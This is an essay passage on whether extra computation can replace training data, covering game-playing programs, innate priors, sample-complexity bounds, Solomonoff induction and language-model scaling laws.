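EMPA scored within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games and did better than people on about two-thirds of the 90. Double DQN, an improved version of the Atari program DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 1,000 times less efficient on 45.

Readers of the LessWrong essay on sample efficiency disagreed about what this proves. One objected that EMPA isn't a deep learning program, so its success is no evidence about deep learning. Another replied that if a known method of inference can match people once it has good priors, much of human efficiency must come from the priors rather than a special learning algorithm. This reader thought the masked game supported the same conclusion, because people are less impressive when they can't use what they know.

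EMPA shows that good priors can be enough for games like these, but not that a network could acquire the same priors through training. Tsividis and colleagues leave open where people get theirs. The program's assumptions also fit the test unusually well. It describes games in part of the same programming language that the researchers used to write them, so its priors may have matched the games better than the players' did. The masked game is weaker support, since people remained far ahead of the program and had not lost all their priors.

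EMPA's score doesn't depend on a fast processor. The games ran in real time for people but waited for each of EMPA's moves. Since the score counts steps, a slower computer should have made the games take longer without making EMPA need more steps.

Visual knowledge can help even with abstract puzzles. The ARC test, from *On the Measure of Intelligence*, uses coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives two to four examples of a transformation, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. Researchers had mostly converted the grids into text for language models. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) treated the grids as pictures and trained a network of only 18 million parameters on ARC puzzles alone.

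A plain version of the network solved about 27% of the test puzzles. Hu and colleagues then built in the two-dimensional layout of the grid and trained the network to expect that a pattern stays the same when it moves or changes size. These changes raised the score to 54.5%, although each new puzzle still came with the same few examples. Several networks combined reached 60.4%, about the human average of 60.2%, though the best human result was 98%.

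Before it saw those few examples, the network had trained on about 400,000 pairs of grids from 400 other puzzles, most of them generated by a program. It learned to ignore position and size by practising on shifted and resized copies, which took extra computation. Adapting to one puzzle took about 70 seconds on a GPU. A faster chip would shorten that time, but somebody still had to realise that moving or resizing a pattern leaves the answer unchanged.

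### What evolution can pass on

Some useful knowledge is present at birth. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that animal behaviour comes mostly from the genome and much less from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig. Natural selection has drawn on the lives of quadrillions of animals, so an animal's own experience is only a small part of the data behind its behaviour.

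People sometimes conclude that evolution is our pretraining. Dwarkesh Patel objects in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the genome is too small to store a pretrained network's parameters. Zador's figures support him:

genome: 3 × 10^9 letters × 2 bits ≈ 6 × 10^9 bits

full list of connections: 10^14 synapses × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10^15 bits

Listing each synapse takes 37 bits, the number needed to pick out one neuron from 100 billion. The full list would be about 600,000 times too big for the genome, even if the genome described nothing except the brain. Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, but at 2 bits per letter it is only 0.75 gigabytes, which makes his objection stronger.

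The genome could still contain rules for building a brain. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is a short instruction that can wire a grid of any size. Zador uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the limit on what one generation can pass to the next. He suggests that this limit favours general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea on a network that recognises handwritten digits. A second network, with only about 2,000 parameters, played the part of the genome and generated all of the first network's roughly 600,000 parameters. The researchers alternated between training the large network and fitting the small one to the result. Eventually the small network generated a large one that recognised 94% of digits before any training of its own, compared with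 10% for guessing and 98% after full training.

This gave the network a head start, but it didn't make later learning faster. On a harder task with colour photographs, a network built in the same way began at 76% and then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had already reached that score. A network that inherited its connections from the digit task learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random starting parameters. Inheritance did help when a network moved from photographs to house numbers and inherited only the first two layers. The experiments are therefore better evidence for innate ability than for faster learning. The digit network was also compressed by a factor of only 322, while a human brain would need compression by a factor of about 600,000.

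Evolution may also have determined what the brain tries to learn. In pretraining, a language model usually has one simple goal, predicting the next token. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone told Patel he suspects that the brain has many goals, which switch on in different areas at different ages and so guide what a child learns. Patel pointed out that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a thousand of them wouldn't take up much of a genome.

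Marblestone illustrated this with spiders, using a theory proposed by Steven Byrnes. An innate circuit makes people flinch when something small and dark darts towards them. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from everything else the person knows, so eventually the word "spider" can trigger the same reaction. The genome has to specify only the darting shape and the flinch, and the brain learns the other triggers.

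Some indirect evidence supports this. Maps of mouse brains show far more specialised cell types in the regions that seem to generate rewards than in the cortex, and the genome would probably need special cell types to wire particular circuits in advance. But Marblestone calls the importance of these goals a hunch and doesn't claim to know how the brain learns so much from so few examples.

If this account is right, evolution is more like the engineers who design a network than the text used to train it. Patel agrees that evolution may have found good settings and goals for learning, while the equivalent of training happens during a person's life. Inherited knowledge of this kind doesn't depend on how fast neurons fire. But a fast computer could search for similar rules much faster than natural selection did. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes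 work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass in which an evolutionary search adjusted only how likely different types of cell were to connect. The resulting networks could control movement without having learned to.

### Why further skills still take so much data

Patel argues that prior knowledge doesn't fully explain why people need fewer examples. If reading trillions of tokens merely made up for what evolution gave us, a pretrained language model should then learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Yet training it in each skill still takes hundreds of experts. A student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

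Those attempts are mostly computation. The problem and the grades come from outside the model, but the model produces the attempts itself, so a thousand attempts at one problem are not the same as a thousand new problems. As with pretraining text, the amount of expert data that companies buy doesn't show how much a model needs. Patel himself says companies can afford very inefficient training because they spread its cost over billions of sessions.

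Han and McClelland's experiment with chess rankings is better evidence for his view. The models could already reverse a comparison, but fine-tuning didn't make use of that ability. At least part of people's advantage in this experiment must have come from how they learned.

Researchers have suggested that several features of the brain may help people learn from fewer examples, including its size, its ability to plan with a model of the world, and the way it stores events and decides what to explore.

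### Learning from one event

Animals can sometimes learn from a single experience. *Engrams of Fast Learning* gives examples such as learning to avoid a taste, recognise a new object or image, or find a place in a maze. The experience may last less than a second.

The best-known rules for how synapses change can't easily explain why people need fewer examples. Under these rules, a synapse strengthens when one neuron repeatedly fires a few milliseconds before another. *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* points out that behaviour usually unfolds over seconds or minutes, so these rules would miss many useful connections.

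Recordings from mice suggest another mechanism. As a mouse explores a new place, a neuron in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, may suddenly begin to respond to one particular spot. This happens after a long surge of voltage in the neuron changes synapses that were active within several seconds of the surge. *Rapid memory encoding in a recurrent network model* reports that experimenters can produce the same effect by injecting current into the neuron. Learning from a single event may also occur in the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, where a few spikes can strengthen synapses, according to *Striatal endocannabinoids drive one-shot learning*.

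Artificial neural networks have only partial counterparts to the brain's one-shot learning. Fine-tuning usually makes small changes to the weights over many steps. In-context learning can work from one example, but the model loses what it learned when the example leaves its input. Wu and Maass (2025) built a simplified version of the hippocampal rule in *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)*. Their model stores an item in one exposure and later recalls it from a partial cue, although each of its synapses has only two possible strengths.

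One-event learning is a better explanation of how people can remember a new fact straight away than of how they work out a general rule from it, because someone can store an event quickly without generalising from it.

The mechanism doesn't rely on speed either, since it connects events that happen seconds apart. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) links the rate of learning to the time between rewards. If that holds generally, how much an animal learns from each sample depends partly on the time between samples, whereas a program that doesn't use timing learns the same amount at any pace.

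### Going back over old experience

Brains may also learn from an event again after it has ended. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) suggests that some of this learning happens during dreams or quiet rest. Many game-playing programs do something similar. EfficientZero V2, for example, stores its past moves and re-evaluates them as it improves, so it can learn something new from an old move.

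Byrnes doubts that replay explains why people need less data. Someone absorbed in a memory isn't paying attention to the world, so replay takes the place of new sensory data instead of adding to it. His objection is weaker for sleep, when people take in little new information anyway. Another reader suggested that people might unconsciously run many fast simulations. Byrnes found this implausible but didn't explain why.

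Replay would benefit most directly from faster hardware, because a faster machine could go over the same events more often. Repetition can help a learner notice what it missed, but it can't provide information that the original experience didn't contain.

### Curiosity and choosing what to look at

Curiosity gives a learner a reason to explore before it has received any reward. Some programs have a version of it. Dubey and colleagues used one that earned a bonus for finding situations it couldn't yet predict. It finished a small game after about 4 million inputs, while a standard program without this bonus had not come close to finishing after 10 million steps.

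EMPA's curiosity is more selective. It looks for two types of object that it hasn't seen touch, and will make a long plan to bring them together. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced this strategy with mostly random exploration, the program failed at many games. Curiosity seems to save the most samples when a learner already has some idea of what is worth finding out.

People can also look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes. One of the essay's readers contrasted this with pretraining, in which a language model learns from text that people wrote for other purposes. Training methods can narrow the difference. One BabyLM winner focused on words that its model predicted poorly, and reinforcement learning gives a model feedback on its own attempts.

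A learner who chooses examples well can need far fewer of them. Suppose a machine has a dial with 1,000 settings and fails at some unknown setting and all those above it. An engineer who always tests the middle of the remaining range will find the first failing setting in about ten tests. Someone who tests settings at random will need about 1,500 on average, because they must test both the first failing setting and the one just below it. A faster processor could choose each test sooner, but it would still need the ten results.

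## Can more thinking replace evidence in principle?

Extra computation can replace samples, but only down to a minimum that depends on how many possibilities the learner has to tell apart. The engineer testing the dial had already reached that minimum. Ten pass-or-fail tests can produce 2^10, or 1,024, different sequences of results, just enough to distinguish 1,000 settings. Nine tests can produce only 512, so they can't always identify the right setting, however long the engineer thinks about the results. Many learners use far more samples than the minimum because using fewer would take too much computing. A faster machine can sometimes reduce the number of samples they need, though a better algorithm usually reduces it more.

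### The minimum number of samples

Suppose a learner has a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true, and receives random examples with correct labels. It discards every hypothesis that gets an example wrong and finally picks any survivor. The standard formula for how many samples are enough is

m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of samples, |H| is the number of hypotheses and ln is the natural logarithm. The highest acceptable error rate is ε, and δ is the acceptable probability that the learner ends up with a hypothesis whose error rate is above ε.

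The proof starts with a hypothesis that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. It gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and m in a row with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Since the list contains at most |H| such hypotheses, the chance that any of them gets all m examples right is below |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

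With a 10% error rate and a 1% risk of failure, 184 samples are enough for a million hypotheses and 253 for a billion. A thousand times as many hypotheses require only 69 more samples because each sample removes a share of the bad hypotheses rather than a fixed number.

Some lists really do need about that many. Suppose a fraction 4ε of all cases are difficult, and that these are spread evenly over d kinds, each with its own unrelated yes-or-no answer. There are 2^d possible combinations of answers, so d = log₂|H|. The learner can only guess about kinds it hasn't seen, and half its guesses will be wrong. To get its average error down to ε, it has to see half the kinds, which takes at least d/2 difficult examples. Only one sample in 1/(4ε) is difficult, so

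m ≥ d/(8ε) ≈ 0.18 × ln|H|/ε

For a long list, where the ln(1/δ) term matters little, this is within a factor of six of the number that suffices. Other lists need fewer samples because many of their hypotheses make similar predictions. Theorists account for this with the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. Decatur, Goldreich and Ron (1997) explain in *Computational Sample Complexity* that the general upper and lower bounds based on it nearly match.

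Computing speed doesn't appear in either formula. A sample helps only if it distinguishes between the remaining candidates, so an example on which they all agree is useless however long the learner studies it. Some things can't be predicted from any number of samples. *Quantitatively Tight Sample Complexity Bounds* gives the example of when a radioactive nucleus will decay.

The minimum is often low, though. There are 2^1000 computer programs exactly 1,000 bits long, but about 7,000 samples would be enough to pick a good one at the same 10% error rate and 1% risk. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) shows that a neural network large enough to represent every predictor that runs within a given time needs a number of examples that grows only as a fixed power of that time. Finding the right parameters can be much harder than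 collecting the examples.

### What unlimited computation would buy

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal predictor with unlimited computation. His method, Solomonoff induction, gives a weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and raises or lowers each weight as data arrive. A program K bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−K). This prior favours simple explanations, because each extra bit halves a program's starting weight.

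Suppose that a program of K bits produces the data, one bit at a time, and that the predictor always bets on whichever next bit it thinks more likely. It gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K), because the true program alone contributes that much. Each time it bets wrongly, it gave the correct bit a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the sequence so far at least halves. That can happen only K times. Therefore

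number of wrong predictions ≤ K

A similar bound applies when the data are partly random. The squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities then add up to at most about 0.35K on average.

If the true program is 500 bits long, the predictor makes at most 500 mistakes in a trillion bits of data. That is extremely sample-efficient, but more computation can't remove the remaining mistakes, because the predictor already has unlimited computation. The bound also doesn't determine when the mistakes happen. If two programs make the same predictions until the next solar eclipse, the predictor can't tell which is right before then.

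A program's length also depends on the programming language, so the choice of language is itself a prior. No real computer, however fast, could run Solomonoff induction exactly, because no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever produce its next bit.

### Finding 20 bits among 1,000

Learning from the fewest possible samples can take a lot of computation, as a puzzle about hidden bits shows. Each example is a string of 1,000 random bits with a label. The label is 1 if an odd number of 20 secret positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. All the labels are correct, and the learner has to find the 20 positions.

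There are about 3.4 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 positions from 1,000, or roughly 2^138. A wrong choice fits a random example half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong choices that remain. After 138 examples, about one wrong choice is left on average. Ten more examples cut the chance that any is left to about one in a thousand.

By then the examples are enough to determine the answer, but the learner still has to find it. Checking every choice at a billion a second would take about 10^25 years. A machine ten million times faster, the ratio Bostrom gave for chips and neurons, would still need 10^18 years, nearly 80 million times the age of the universe.

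With about 1,000 examples, simple linear algebra is enough. The learner assigns each position an unknown, which is 1 if the position is secret and 0 if it isn't. Each example then says whether the sum of certain unknowns is odd or even, which makes it an equation. A thousand independent equations determine the thousand unknowns, and solving them takes at most about a billion simple steps. (Some random examples only repeat what earlier ones imply, so the learner should collect about ten extra.)

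The learner can also use the 138 examples much more efficiently by treating each set of 20 positions as two sets of ten. It works out what labels each set of ten would produce, stores the results in a sorted list, and looks for two sets whose labels combine to give the real ones. This "meet-in-the-middle" search has to process only 2.6 × 10^23 sets.

| Method | Examples | Time at a billion steps a second | Time on a machine 10 million times faster |
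|---|---|---|---|
| Check every choice | about 138 | 10^25 years | 10^18 years |
| Meet in the middle | about 138 | 8 million years | 10 months |
| Linear algebra | about 1,000 | 1 second | a tenth of a microsecond |

The better search cuts the time by a factor of about 10^18, far more than the faster machine's 10^7. Together they bring it down to ten months, and the learner needs only a seventh as many examples as it would with linear algebra. So faster computation can reduce the need for data, but here only with a good algorithm. The search would also need about 4.5 trillion terabytes of memory, which a higher clock rate doesn't provide.

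### Trade-offs in general

The puzzle doesn't prove that a fast learner has to use more data, since somebody might find a fast method that needs only 138 examples. To prove that it does, theorists have to assume that some computing problem is hard. They usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³.

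Decatur and colleagues defined computational sample complexity as the number of examples a learner needs if it has to finish in polynomial time. They constructed learning problems in which this number is far above the minimum. Most of the data looks random but is generated from a short secret key, which rare examples reveal a little at a time. A learner with unlimited time can try every key until one fits the common examples, while an efficient learner has to collect enough of the rare ones. By making these rarer, the researchers could make the gap as large as any fixed power of n. If n is 1,000, the efficient learner might need a million times as many examples.

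This result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. benwr (2026), in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, gives the example of multiplying two large prime numbers, which is much easier than recovering them from the product. Under a similar cryptographic assumption, *Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning* proves that a learner with unlimited time can learn simple lists of if-then rules from a fixed number of examples, while an efficient learner needs almost as many examples as there are input bits.

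*Using More Data to Speed-up Training Time* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Tromer, 2012) extended the idea to problems in which no hypothesis fits the data perfectly. According to Shalev-Shwartz's 2011 slides of the same title, about 1/ε² examples are enough for a learner that can take around 2^n steps, while about n/ε² examples reduce the work to n³/ε⁶ steps. Ignoring constants, if n is 1,000 and ε is 0.1, the choice is between 100 examples with 10^301 steps and 100,000 examples with 10^15 steps.

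Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors*, considered these earlier constructions too artificial to be of practical interest. They studied a more natural task, in which the learner makes a yes-or-no prediction from n features, at most three of which are active at once. A website might choose an advertisement this way, using the few words in a search query. The learner has to do about as well as the best rule that adds up the weights of the active features and compares the total with a threshold.

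Without a time limit, about n/ε² examples are enough. A simple efficient method records the most common label for every possible combination of features, which takes about n³/ε² examples. Daniely and colleagues found an efficient method that needs only about n²/ε². They also proved that, if a certain problem about random logic formulas is hard, no efficient method can succeed with only n/ε². With n at 1,000 and ε at 0.1, about 100,000 examples are enough without a time limit, while their method needs about 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. When at most two features are active, the gap between learning with and without a time limit almost disappears.

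Extra computation could in principle save a great deal of data in all these problems, but a faster chip wouldn't necessarily provide enough computation. Ten million is about 2^23, so a machine ten million times faster can try every possible key in the same time if the key is about 23 bits longer. That makes no practical difference when the key has 1,000 bits.

### Which assumptions still stand?

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), an assumption behind many results about hard problems. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. According to ETH, any method must take at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that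 OpenAI's algorithm needs only about

2^(constant × n × log log n ÷ √(log n)) steps

This eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any fixed c, but much faster than any fixed power of n. The saving also appears very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, log log n ÷ √(log n) is about 1.05 when n is 1,000 and 0.97 when n is a million. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation appeared a month later.

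Most of the learning results don't depend on ETH, because they assume only that certain problems have no polynomial-time solution. The main exception is part of Blanc, Koch and colleagues' *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025). In their construction, a useful example contains a logic formula and one digit of its encoded solution. A slow learner can solve the formula from one useful example, while a fast learner has to collect the solution digit by digit.

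Their basic result assumes only that RP ≠ NP. Roughly, this means that no polynomial-time method, even one that makes random choices, can solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Under this assumption, an efficient learner needs more than about log n samples for a task that a slow learner can do with a fixed number. Their sharper results assume a version of ETH that covers methods with random choices, and its generalisation to other problems.

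| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Decatur and colleagues | One-way functions exist | Unproved, not refuted |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | One-way functions exist that never give two inputs the same output | Unproved, not refuted |
| Daniely and colleagues | No polynomial-time method can certify that typical random 3-SAT formulas have no solution | Unproved, not refuted |
| Blanc and colleagues, basic result | RP ≠ NP | Unproved, not refuted |
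| Blanc and colleagues, sharper results | ETH for methods with random choices, and a generalisation | False |

The version of ETH that allows random choices is also false, because Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster-than-exponential algorithm that makes no random choices. The generalisation is false because the new algorithm also speeds up the simulation of a much wider class of problems, as Computational Complexity explains.

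Blanc and colleagues may still be right that the gap is large, since a conclusion can be true even if an assumption behind it is false. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) suggests a weaker assumption instead, that for some c between 0 and 1, no method solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n^c) steps. If that also holds for methods that make random choices, Blanc and colleagues' theorem would still imply that an efficient learner needs more than about n^c samples. If c is 0.9 and n is 1,000, n^c is about 500.

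The surviving assumptions could still fail because, as benwr points out, nobody has proved that the problems behind cryptography are hard. Ben-Sasson (2026) reports in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that Anthropic has found an algorithm that could in theory solve some of them. That doesn't refute the assumption behind Decatur and colleagues' result, which requires only that some one-way function exists. But if RP equaled NP, efficient learners could get close to the minimum number of samples for almost every type of hypothesis theorists commonly study. A discovery about algorithms could therefore save far more data than a faster chip.

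### Three frames of a falling apple

In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, a civilisation much cleverer than ours receives a message from stars that flicker once a second. Its scientists spend decades on a few grids of about four million bits each and work out much of the physics of the senders' world. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. A superintelligence watching a webcam, he writes, would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though Newton's theory might still be ahead. (Three frames are the fewest that can show acceleration, because two give only a single speed.)

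Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit. One more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. He argues that this limit is far beyond anything people achieve.

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the physicist titotal took Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would consider general relativity reasonably likely, and replied that the frames fit many other explanations. The ground might exert the same pull on everything, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as massive as anything in view.

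Two apples falling side by side would even seem to count against Newton, because they don't visibly attract each other. If each has a mass of 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, gravity moves each one just over a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) A light breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a heavy ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. titotal concludes that intelligence can't replace experiments that isolate one cause at a time.

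Defenders answered that a learner can consider a hypothesis without confirming it. One argued that Newton's theory and general relativity both predict what the camera records, so the frames favour neither, and that a mind familiar with curved geometry might find relativity about as simple as Newton's theory. titotal objected that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols and is much easier to simulate. The defender replied that a law can be simple to state and still be hard to calculate with. titotal accepted that relativity might count as the simpler theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, but not for a mind that had seen only three frames. The defender declined to defend the three-frame claim.

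Counting bits doesn't settle the dispute. A few images can contain megabytes, and one commenter says Yudkowsky estimated that the laws of physics take only about 500 bits to describe. But a hypothesis that predicts the images also has to describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which probably takes many more bits than the laws. Solomonoff induction favours the shortest complete description, which might combine the wrong laws with a simpler account of the scene.

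Comparing the two theories directly is more informative:

odds after the frames = odds before × (probability of the frames under relativity ÷ probability under Newton)

Near the Earth's surface, the effects of relativity are about one part in a billion. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame falls about 2 centimetres by the third, so relativity and Newton's theory give predictions that differ by less than the width of an atom. A tiny change in the assumed strength of gravity would hide even that difference. The ratio in brackets is therefore almost exactly 1, and the odds stay almost the same as the prior odds. If relativity takes ten more bits to describe than Newton's theory, it starts about a thousand times less likely and remains so even after three million frames.

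This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's literal claim, because a mind with enough time could think of general relativity before it saw any frames. The apple might even prompt the idea. Einstein started from the fact that gravity feels the same as acceleration, and the same fact makes titotal's spaceship hard to rule out. But titotal is right that the frames couldn't give the superintelligence good reason to believe the theory.

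Having the right theory on the list would still reduce the data the superintelligence needed later, because it could work out which observation to make. General relativity predicts that the Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds (about 0.0005 degrees), twice as much as Newtonian gravity predicts. Good photographs of one eclipse could therefore distinguish the two theories, which no number of ordinary webcam videos of apples could do.

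## Can computing power replace training data in language models?

Computing power can replace some of the text that a language model learns from, but the savings so far are small compared with the gap between models and people. A leading model learns from around 250,000 times as much language as a child hears. In experiments with 100 to 200 million tokens, about as much as a child hears, researchers used far more computing per token to match the results of training on five to ten times as much text. According to the standard formula, even an infinitely large model would reduce the text needed by only about the same factor. Extra computing also seems to replace less data as the amount of data grows.

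### How loss depends on size and data

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. Researchers average this loss over every token of a text that the model didn't train on, and also call the result log-perplexity.

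In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, describes the results with one formula, often called the Chinchilla law after a model they trained:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, each of which the model reads once. The other five letters are constants, which researchers estimate by fitting the formula to their results.

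- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can always know what a writer will put next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. It shrinks as the model grows, and α determines how quickly.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited text. It shrinks as the model reads more, and β determines how quickly.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the formula to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. For a model with 600 million parameters that reads 12 billion tokens, their constants give

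L = 1.35 + 0.672 + 0.685 = 2.707

A loss of 2.707 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 7%. With unlimited parameters and text, the loss would be 1.35, which corresponds to a probability of about 26%. Unlimited parameters alone would remove only the middle term.

### How much text would an infinitely large model save?

We can use the formula to compare an infinitely large model with a compute-optimal one, which reaches the lowest possible loss for its number of FLOPs. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOPs, so a developer with a fixed number of FLOPs has to choose between a bigger model and more text.

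Suppose the developer makes the model 1% bigger and trains it on 1% less text. The size term falls by about α% of its value, and the data term rises by about β% of its value. At the best split these changes cancel, since otherwise the swap or its reverse would lower the loss. So

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together come to

A/N^α + B/D^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

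An infinitely large model has no size term. It reaches the same loss with a smaller number of tokens, D∞, when its data term alone equals that sum:

B/D∞^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D ÷ D∞ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. With those values, the size term is 82% as large as the data term, so removing it lets the data term grow by 82%. The data term changes slowly, and halving it takes about 12 times as much text. Letting it grow by 82% therefore means the model needs 8.5 times fewer tokens.

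Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in the original estimates and published corrected ones in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). The corrections didn't noticeably change the saving, though they did change the exponents.

| Estimate | α | β | Text saved by an infinitely large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 7 times |
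| Qin and colleagues, 2026 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 8.5 times |

### Does the brain need little data because it is big?

People sometimes attribute the brain's ability to learn from little data to its size, as the LessWrong essay on sample efficiency did when it compared people with self-driving cars. The brain has 150 trillion synapses, which is 54 times the number of parameters in Kimi K3, one of the largest models whose size is public. If each synapse counts as a parameter, we can use the scaling law to test this explanation.

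With Hoffmann's constants, a model 54 times larger than the compute-optimal size would need 5.5 times less text to reach the same loss. Even an infinitely large model would need only 8.5 times less. A child's 100 million words are about 133 million tokens. An infinitely large model trained only on those would do about as well as a compute-optimal model trained on 1.1 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 3.9, compared with about 2.0 for a model of GPT-3's size (175 billion parameters) trained on 300 billion tokens. So size alone wouldn't let a network trained in the usual way learn language from as little text as a child's 100 million words.

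Model size matters more in comparisons with commercial models, because these are rarely compute-optimal. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on much more text than the formula recommends. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say that leading models get up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount for their size. An infinitely large model could match such a model with about 140 times less text, but the ratio between a leading model's text and a child's is more than a thousand times larger than that.

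These figures apply the formula far beyond the range in which it was tested. A brain that learned from 133 million tokens would have over a million synapses per token, whereas the largest model in one of the most extreme experiments on limited text had seven parameters per token. The constants are uncertain even within the tested range. Taking α and β from the ends of Qin and colleagues' 95% ranges gives savings from about 6 to 13 times.

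The shape of the formula may also be wrong when text is scarce. It adds the size term to the data term, which implies that a shortage of text raises the loss of small and large models by the same amount. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models repeatedly on 100 to 400 million tokens and found that the shortage raised the loss of larger models more. If that continues, an infinitely large model would save less than the formula predicts.

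The brain also learns differently from a standard language model, so the constants in the calculation could be different for it, and size might save far more data. The calculation is evidence that size alone doesn't explain why the brain needs so little data, but it can't show that a smaller brain would learn just as well.

### Getting more out of 200 million tokens

A developer with plenty of computing power and little text can change the training recipe instead of only enlarging the model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computing. They estimated that a standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best one.

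They first tried the two obvious uses of extra computing, rereading the text and using a larger model. Both helped at first. But after too many passes through the text, a model with 300 million parameters began to overfit, meaning it learned the peculiarities of its training text and got worse at predicting new text. Increasing the size soon stopped helping too, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The Chinchilla law can't describe this, because under that law, loss always falls as the model grows.

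Regularisation, a family of methods that discourage overfitting, solved the problem. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then keeps a large value only if many examples keep pushing it there, which makes it harder for the model to memorise a single sentence. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the two largest models did best at 3.2, about thirty times higher.

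With the stronger setting, larger models were reliably better, and the results fitted this curve:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters

This is a more direct test of the argument from brain size, because it uses roughly as many words as a child encounters. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss is already within 0.04 of the limit of 3.43, so making the model another 100,000 times larger, to give it as many parameters as a brain has synapses, would barely lower the loss.

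The next improvement came from training several models and averaging their predictions. Such a group of models is called an ensemble. Its members had the same design and training text but started from different random parameters and read the text in different orders. Together, three models of 300 million parameters achieved a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues estimated that an ensemble with unlimited members would reach a loss of 3.34, or 3.27 after adjusting how each member trained.

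They explain this with a theory from earlier work on ensembles. Several clues may each be enough to make a prediction, but a single model tends to learn one and not the rest. For example, a model might recognise a recipe by its verbs or by its ingredients. Separately trained models learn different clues by chance, so together they use more of the information in the text. This would also explain why the best members of a large ensemble were more overfitted than the best single model.

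An ensemble takes a lot of computation to use, since every member has to process every request. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate the predictions of another, removes most of that computation. Kim and colleagues distilled eight models into one with 300 million parameters and kept 83% of the improvement. They also got a better model by distilling one into a fresh copy of the same size. They supplied no additional text in either case.

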